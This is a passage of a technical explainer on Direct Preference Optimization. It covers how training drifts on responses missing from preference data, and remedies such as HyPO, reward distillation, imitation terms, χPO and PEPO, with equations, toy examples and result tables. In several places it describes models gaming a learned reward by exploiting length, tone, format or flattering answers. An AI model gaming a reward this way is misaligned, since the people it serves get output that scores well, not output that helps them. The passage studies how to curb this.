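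Rafailov and colleagues tested length bias more directly by repeating their 2.8B experiment with a correction that discourages the model from exploiting length. Win rates still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. Length therefore isn't the whole explanation. Models can also pick up other superficial features, such as a confident tone or a particular format, which the correction doesn't address, and extend them to unseen responses in the same way.

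Then there is the sheer amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much any method can gain from M comparisons. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If the policy's divergence from the reference model is at most K, its average reward can rise by at most

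σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second quantity in the minimum comes from missing responses. Because rewards are independent, comparisons give no information about a response outside the data, and the best estimate of its reward is the overall average. Once K reaches the logarithm, extra divergence brings no further gain. The logarithm grows very slowly, so raising pM from 10,000 to 100,000 increases the limit by 11%, from 4.45σ to 4.94σ.

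Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with explicit reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judgement, labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Limited data can therefore cap the useful divergence even when nothing specific to DPO is involved and the labels contain no noise.

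Their experiment also shows that reward models can improve without strict identifiability. They divided 600 responses to each prompt into 300 separate pairs, which leaves 299 free directions among those responses alone. The reward models still improved as the number of pairs grew, presumably because what the networks learned from one pair generalized to others.

A similar setup could separate the effect of having too few comparisons from the effect of non-identifiability. With 300 comparisons per prompt, researchers could label 300 separate pairs or link 301 responses in a single chain, which leaves no free direction among them. The two designs should perform about equally well if only the number of comparisons matters, so a better result from the chain would suggest that the missing links matter too. Because the chain covers about half as many responses, a fair test would also need separate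 pairs drawn from the same 301 responses, with some pairs labelled twice.

For DPO itself, the most informative experiment would be to train several copies of one reference model on the same pairs, varying only the random seed or the optimiser, until all the copies reach the same loss on every pair. Researchers could then compare the probabilities the copies assign to a fixed set of unseen responses, and the quality of new samples from each copy. Large differences would show that what the loss leaves undetermined affects a real model's behaviour.

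An experiment could test the remedy by comparing two uses of the same number of new labels. More labels on the existing pairs should reduce the differences between runs if noise causes them, but would leave every free direction undetermined. Labels that compare the existing responses with samples from the trained models should reduce the differences if non-identifiability causes them. None of the experiments above makes this comparison. Iterative DPO comes closest, but it changes the labels and the reference model at the same time.

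## What can constrain the responses that the data leave out?

Relabelling a pair of responses can't determine the probability of a third, so a fix needs information from elsewhere. C2-DPO and Proximalized Preference Optimization use the reference probabilities of the labelled responses, which leaves open how the unseen responses share the remaining probability. Other methods sample new responses, score them with a reward model, imitate responses known to be good, or rely on assumptions about where the data came from. Most of these methods limit the probability of good unseen responses as well as bad ones.

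### New samples without labels

RLHF's penalty reaches every response because it averages over what the policy itself writes. Song and colleagues add the same penalty to DPO in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which minimises

DPO loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Each training step uses a batch of recorded pairs for the first term and a batch of fresh responses from the current policy for the second, the penalty. The penalty adjusts the log-probability of each fresh response with a weight of λ times its log-ratio. If a response has become 1,000 times as probable as under the reference model, the penalty lowers its log-probability with a weight of 6.9λ. If a response has become less probable, the penalty raises its log-probability. HyPO needs neither labels for the fresh responses nor a reward model.

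In the four-response example, policies P and R have the same DPO loss, but with β = 1 and λ = 1 their HyPO losses are 0.49 and 1.31. The policy with the lowest HyPO loss is (0.458, 0.052, 0.368, 0.122), which makes both unseen responses 22% more likely than under the reference model. As λ shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches (0.43, 0, 0.43, 0.14), which is the reference model with the rejected response removed. Even a very small penalty therefore removes every free direction, provided that training runs long enough to reach the optimum. The penalty treats responses 3 and 4 alike, whatever their quality.

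Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO under local coverage doesn't strictly apply to HyPO, because the guarantee requires discarding every policy whose divergence exceeds a fixed limit. Nobody can do that with a neural network, so HyPO replaces the limit with a penalty whose weight, λ, has to be tuned by experiment.

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as judge and three random seeds.

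| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

The divergence fell by at least a quarter in both cases, but 49 is still large for summaries of at most 53 tokens. At that divergence, the tokens the policy chooses are, on a geometric average, at least 2.5 times as probable as under the reference model, compared with 3.7 times for DPO. HyPO also drifted less than DPO over five passes through the data. Its win rates remained below those others had reported for PPO.

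HyPO's advantage over DPO on chat was partly that it degraded the model less. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

### Scores from a reward model

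A KL penalty can't distinguish a good unseen response from a bad one. A reward model at least offers an estimate, and Fisch and colleagues transfer its scores to the policy without reinforcement learning. Their distillation loss for two responses to a prompt is

(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β · log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β · log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])².

The distillation loss for two responses is zero when the gap between their implicit rewards equals the gap between the reward model's scores for them. The pair needs no human label, so it can contain any two responses. Developers can also compute all the scores before training starts, using a reward model much larger than the policy.

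According to their Theorem 1, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the reward r. The proof assumes that the reward is finite, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that the pairs used for distillation cover every combination of responses. It doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model.

The assumption that matters for unseen responses is that the pairs cover them. The loss depends only on differences of log-ratios, so the earlier count of free directions still applies. If developers distil on the original preference pairs, as Fisch and colleagues did in their experiments, the policy learns a finite margin for each pair and the unseen responses stay undetermined. To determine the policy in the four-response example, developers would have to add pairs that link responses 3 and 4 to the other two. Labelling those pairs takes only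 a few calls to the reward model, but the policy then depends on how the reward model scores responses 3 and 4.

A finite margin is still useful. Fisch and colleagues analyse DPO on a bag-of-words policy, which ignores word order and has one parameter per token. When y_w and y_l differ in a few tokens, DPO moves probability away from y_w and towards a text that repeats whichever token is most overrepresented in y_w relative to y_l. This shift has no natural stopping point with DPO's one-sided labels, but distillation stops it once the margin reaches its target.

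Since a single reward model may be wrong, they also propose a pessimistic version with a family of them. It looks for the policy whose improvement over the reference model is largest under the least favourable reward model in the family:

max over π, min over i: E_π[rᵢ] − E_ref[rᵢ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

According to Theorem 2, the solution is the policy with the lowest KL(π_ref ‖ π) among those that are optimal for some reward model in the family. The theorem requires the family to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. For example, a family might contain only two reward models, one that scores two responses 1 and 0 and another that scores them 0 and 1. If the responses are equally likely under the reference model and β = 1, the optimal policy for each reward model gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73% and has a worst-case value of −0.34.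 Leaving the reference model unchanged gives a worst-case value of 0. Theorem 2 would give this better policy only if the family included the average of the two reward models.

In practice, training distils from whichever reward model currently fits the policy best and adds a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π). To test the method, Fisch and colleagues deliberately biased the preference data. They labelled TL;DR pairs with an "oracle" reward model, which scored the longer summary higher 61% of the time. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, trained small PaLM 2 policies on each set, and scored the results with the oracle.

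When the longer summary was preferred at most half the time, every method that used distillation beat DPO and IPO. Distilling from a family of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, generally did best, but when longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling from a single reward model did best. DPO with the penalty but no distillation did no better than the distilled versions.

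The family of five reward models worked because its designers knew that length was the problem. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy mostly followed the reward models with the opposite bias. A family made from successive checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results. On the Helpfulness data, which had no planted bias, the best version won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

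Online and iterative DPO also use a reward model's labels, but apply them to responses the current policy writes, which requires generating text throughout training. If training moved towards policy R, comparisons involving response 3 would soon enter the data.

### Imitating responses known to be good

Developers can also restrain a policy by adding a term that rewards it for giving probability to particular responses, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use the loss

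DPO loss − α · E_base[log π(y|x)],

where the average is over a chosen baseline distribution. It can be the preferred responses in the data or samples from the initial model.

In Xu and colleagues' three-response bandit, the only label ranks y₁ above y₂, and DPO can favour y₃, which is missing from the data. With y₁ as the baseline, the only optimal policy is (1, 0, 0), which always chooses y₁.

When each response has its own parameter, the added term gives every unseen response exactly its baseline probability at the optimum, for any positive α. Multiplying the probabilities of all compared responses by the same factor doesn't change the DPO loss, so only the added term determines their total probability and the probability of each unseen response. That term is an average of log-probabilities under the baseline, and it is highest when these probabilities match the baseline's.

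If the baseline is the reference model, responses 3 and 4 in the four-response example keep their probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. If the baseline is the set of preferred responses, which takes less compute and is more common, both probabilities fall to zero. A language model with shared parameters won't match these numbers exactly, but imitating preferred responses still lowers the probability of all responses unlike them, including better answers that nobody recorded.

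Liu and colleagues derive the loss from a max-min problem like POWER's, in which the policy has to do well under the least favourable reward that fits the comparisons. Swapping the maximum and the minimum lets the policy respond to a fixed reward r. Its best response contributes β · log Z to the objective, and the baseline contributes −E_base[r]. Substituting the implicit reward for r turns the sum into −β · E_base[log π/π_ref], which is the imitation term apart from a constant.

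Their guarantee for the original max-min problem depends on single-policy coverage. The shortfall relative to any given policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy, and not on the coverage of all policies, as in Song and colleagues' result for DPO. Huang and colleagues' measure of coverage can be written as

C(π) = Σ_y π(y|x)² / μ(y|x), averaged over prompts,

where μ is the data-collecting distribution. A policy identical to μ has C = 1. One that samples only from the better 10% of μ's responses has C = 10, while one that always gives a particular text with probability 10^−30 under μ has C = 10^30. Liu and colleagues' bound on the shortfall grows with the square of their coverage coefficient and shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons.

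In experiments with two series of Zephyr models, the combined loss beat DPO on held-out prompts, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and it lowered the probability of preferred responses much less than DPO did.

### Why the imitation term can fail

The guarantee for the max-min problem applies to the practical loss only if the maximum and minimum can be swapped. As in the pessimistic version of distillation, this requires a convex family of rewards. Neural networks of a fixed size don't form a convex family, because averaging the outputs of two networks generally gives a function that no single network of that size computes.

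Huang and colleagues show that the failure can be serious. In the counterexample, two possible reward functions disagree about which of two rare actions is good, and the reference model gives both actions the same probability. The two candidate policies are symmetric, so the imitation term has the same value for both and can't help choose between them.

A single-prompt version shows the size of the effect. The reference model gives the safe action a probability of 50%, a worthless common action 40%, and two rare actions 5% each. The safe action has a reward of 0.5. The rare actions have rewards of 1 and 0, but training happens to settle on the reward function that swaps them. The table shows the outcome at β = 0.2 and includes χPO, which the next part explains.

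| Method | Safe action | Bad rare action | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with or without the imitation term | 44% | 53% | 0.22 |
| Imitation term, averages of the two rewards allowed | 79% | 8% | 0.47 |
| χPO with the wrong reward function | 70% | 15% | 0.36 |

Allowing averages helps because the average reward function scores both rare actions 0.5, so neither scores higher than the safe one. In the full counterexample, a second prompt means that a large β also lowers the policy's reward. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), then with probability at least 6%, the policy's reward is at least 1/16 below that of always choosing the safe action. If β is larger, the shortfall is at least a constant divided by log n, so it shrinks extremely slowly as data accumulate. These shortfalls occur even though the data cover the safe action well, with C = 2.

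The construction disproves a general guarantee for the practical loss, but it has only two reward functions to choose from, so it gives little evidence of how often the imitation term fails in a language model. Researchers also disagree about a related result by Cen and colleagues. Huang and colleagues describe it as a single-policy guarantee for linear policies, but Barla, Nevali and colleagues say that its bound still contains a term for the coverage of all policies (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026).

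### A penalty that grows faster

Penalties differ enormously in how they treat an improbable response. Suppose a policy gives half its probability to a text with a reference probability of 10^−30 and halves the probability of everything else. The imitation term, with the reference model as its baseline, rises by only 0.69α. HyPO's KL divergence is 34. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]²,

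is about 10^29.

Huang and colleagues build this divergence into a DPO-like method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). They start from the objective

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

With z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the best policy satisfies r(x,y) = β · (z + log z) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. As in DPO, that term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The loss is therefore DPO's with log z replaced by the link function φ(z) = z + log z. The margin is also clipped at a set limit. The KL term stays in the objective because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give a response zero probability, and the formula for the reward then fails.

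For large z, φ grows almost in proportion to z, while the logarithm grows much more slowly. The same reward advantage therefore raises a response's probability much less under χPO than under the KL penalty. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to 485 million, but the χPO optimum can multiply it by at most about 18. In the earlier example of overrated flattering answers, RLHF raised their share from 0.01% to 69%, whereas the χPO optimum for the same scores would raise it to 0.09%.

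This protection comes from combining the link function with a limit on rewards. χPO's loss on recorded pairs still leaves as many free directions as DPO's. At β = 1, χPO separates policies P and R, with losses of 0.10 and 0.31. But R can match P's loss if its probability of response 2 falls from 0.0027 to 0.0008 and the difference goes to response 3. The modified policy still writes response 3 about 94% of the time. Clipping the margin of recorded pairs doesn't prevent this either, because it puts no limit on the implicit reward of response 3.

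The guarantee rules out such policies by assumption. Theorem 3.1 requires that:

- the reference model produced both responses in every pair, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and R_max;
- the policy class contains the best policy for the χPO objective;
- implicit-reward gaps, computed with φ, never exceed V_max for any pair of responses, recorded or not.

With a suitable β, the shortfall relative to any policy π* is then at most a constant times

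V_max · exp(2R_max) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. The best β depends on C(π*), which developers don't know, and a choice that works for every π* at once makes the bound grow with C instead of √C.

The proof relies on a property of the chi-squared divergence. If a reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on pairs from the reference model, its average error on another policy's responses is at most a constant times √((1 + χ²) · ε²). The penalty therefore increases roughly with how unreliable a policy's reward estimate might be. The guarantee depends on preferences following Bradley-Terry scores. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a single-policy guarantee if preferences can follow any pattern, including cycles.

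They compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, again with three seeds. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO do not differ meaningfully at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one training pass, but χPO still works at settings where DPO does very badly. Part of this advantage follows from χPO's definition, since the same β imposes a stronger penalty than it does in DPO. Even so, DPO's best result in the table is no better than χPO's.

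### Pessimism when the source of the data is unknown

χPO treats the reference model as a guide to what the data cover, which fails for datasets such as UltraFeedback. Its answers come from a range of models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities developers can't compute. Barla and colleagues show what can go wrong in a bandit with three actions. The data concentrate on the best action (93%), but the reference model gives it only 0.025% and puts almost everything on a worse one. χPO interprets the best action's high estimated reward as unreliable and fails to choose it, even though the data cover it very well.

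Barla and colleagues measure reliability through disagreement instead. Their method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), works as follows:

1. Split the preference data into L separate subsets.
2. Train one DPO-style policy on each subset, with a small shift inside the sigmoid that reduces the margin needed to fit a label. Each policy is a lightweight adapter, a small set of extra weights, on a shared frozen model.
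3. When answering a prompt, give each response a probability proportional to the lowest value of π_ℓ(y|x) · exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)) among the L policies.

Here ζ_ℓ is policy ℓ's average log-ratio over the responses to that prompt in the other subsets. A response ends up probable only if every policy makes it probable.

Suppose the ensemble consists of P and R from the four-response example. Before the correction, R gives the compared responses about 1/80 of the probability that P does. The factor exp(−ζ) removes this difference, so the two policies agree on responses 1 and 2. R's value for response 3 is then about 500 times P's, so the minimum selects P's value and the final policy is P. Without the correction, response 3 would have a probability of 71% after taking the minimum. This difference matters for new prompts, which have no recorded responses from which to compute ζ.

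The method also requires the policies to assign different implicit rewards to missing responses. A response missing from every subset appears in no loss, so all L policies could give it the same excessive implicit reward, and the minimum would be excessive too. Policies that share a frozen model and start from the same reference may well extrapolate in the same direction, for instance towards longer answers. The algorithm as defined accepts any minimiser of each loss, so whether it is pessimistic about such a response depends on which minimisers training finds.

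For a problem with finitely many prompts and responses, each with its own parameter, Theorem 3.3 bounds the shortfall by a constant times

√(C(π*) · exp(R_max) · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ)/N),

ignoring smaller factors, where |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of responses. Developers need to know neither μ nor C(π*). But with 10^470 possible responses, |A|² makes the bound meaningless for language models. The theorem also sets L to 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|²/δ), which would be more than 7,500 policies for a single prompt with responses of that length.

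In practice, two or three were enough. Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured how often each beat its initial version on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Choosing the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs didn't avoid the problem, because checkpoints with higher losses often had better win rates. The next table compares PEPO with two other pessimistic methods, each at its best point in training.

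| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These are clear gains, but PEPO combines several policies at generation time, while the other methods use one. Comparing PEPO with an ensemble that averages its members instead of taking the minimum would show how much of the gain comes from pessimism.

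Exact sampling from PEPO's policy can also be slow. The procedure draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the other members agree. If the minimum values sum to only 0.01, it may take 300 draws to have a 95% chance of accepting a response. Barla and colleagues therefore apply the minimum token by token in their main experiments. They also tried a milder rule for whole responses, which uses the average probability minus 0.1 standard deviations. However, the theory requires subtracting at least one standard deviation with two members and 1.4 with three.

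### What the repairs cost, and which good responses they lose

In the example with responses A, B and C, the best policy raises the probability of C from 20% to 53%, although annotators compared only A and B. The table shows the probability each method would give C if labels were unlimited and correct, β were 1 and every response had its own parameter.

| Method | Main extra cost | Probability of C |
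|---|---|---|
| HyPO with a very small λ | generating text during training | 22% |
| Imitating the reference model | samples from the reference model | 20% |
| Imitating preferred responses | none | near 0% |
| Distillation on pairs that include C, accurate reward model | a reward model and extra responses | 53% |
| The same, but the reward model scores C at −1 | a reward model and extra responses | 5% |
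| χPO | pairs that come from the reference model | undetermined; 34% if it learns the true rewards |
| PEPO | several adapters and slower generation | depends on the lowest value in the ensemble |

HyPO and the imitation term would give C the same probability even if it were the worst response. Both keep C's probability near a baseline, which prevents a large mistake but also gives up most of the possible gain. Imitating preferred responses takes the least compute of the options, but it loses the most when the recorded answers are mediocre.

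χPO gives up good responses that the reference model rarely writes. If the flattering answers in the earlier example had been the best ones, χPO would still have raised them only to 0.09%. Lowering β to 0.001 would bring them to about 10%, but it would do the same for any other rare response that the learned reward overestimates.

PEPO misses good responses that have few labels. Each comparison falls into only one subset, so only one policy trains on it. If a rare response wins, that policy raises its probability but the others don't, so the minimum across policies doesn't rise. If the response loses, that policy lowers its probability, and the minimum falls with it. Dynamic labels weaken the effect of both wins and losses, whereas PEPO in this case removes only the effect of wins. PEPO's output also isn't a single trained model, so developers can't use it as the starting point for another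 stage of training.

Distillation is the only method in the table that can raise or lower the probability of C according to an estimate of its quality. It is therefore the most vulnerable to errors in the reward model, whose estimate for C comes from the same comparisons of A and B. Using a pessimistic family of reward models reduces this vulnerability, but if the family is broad enough to include one that gives C a low score, C will stay close to its reference probability even when it is the best answer.
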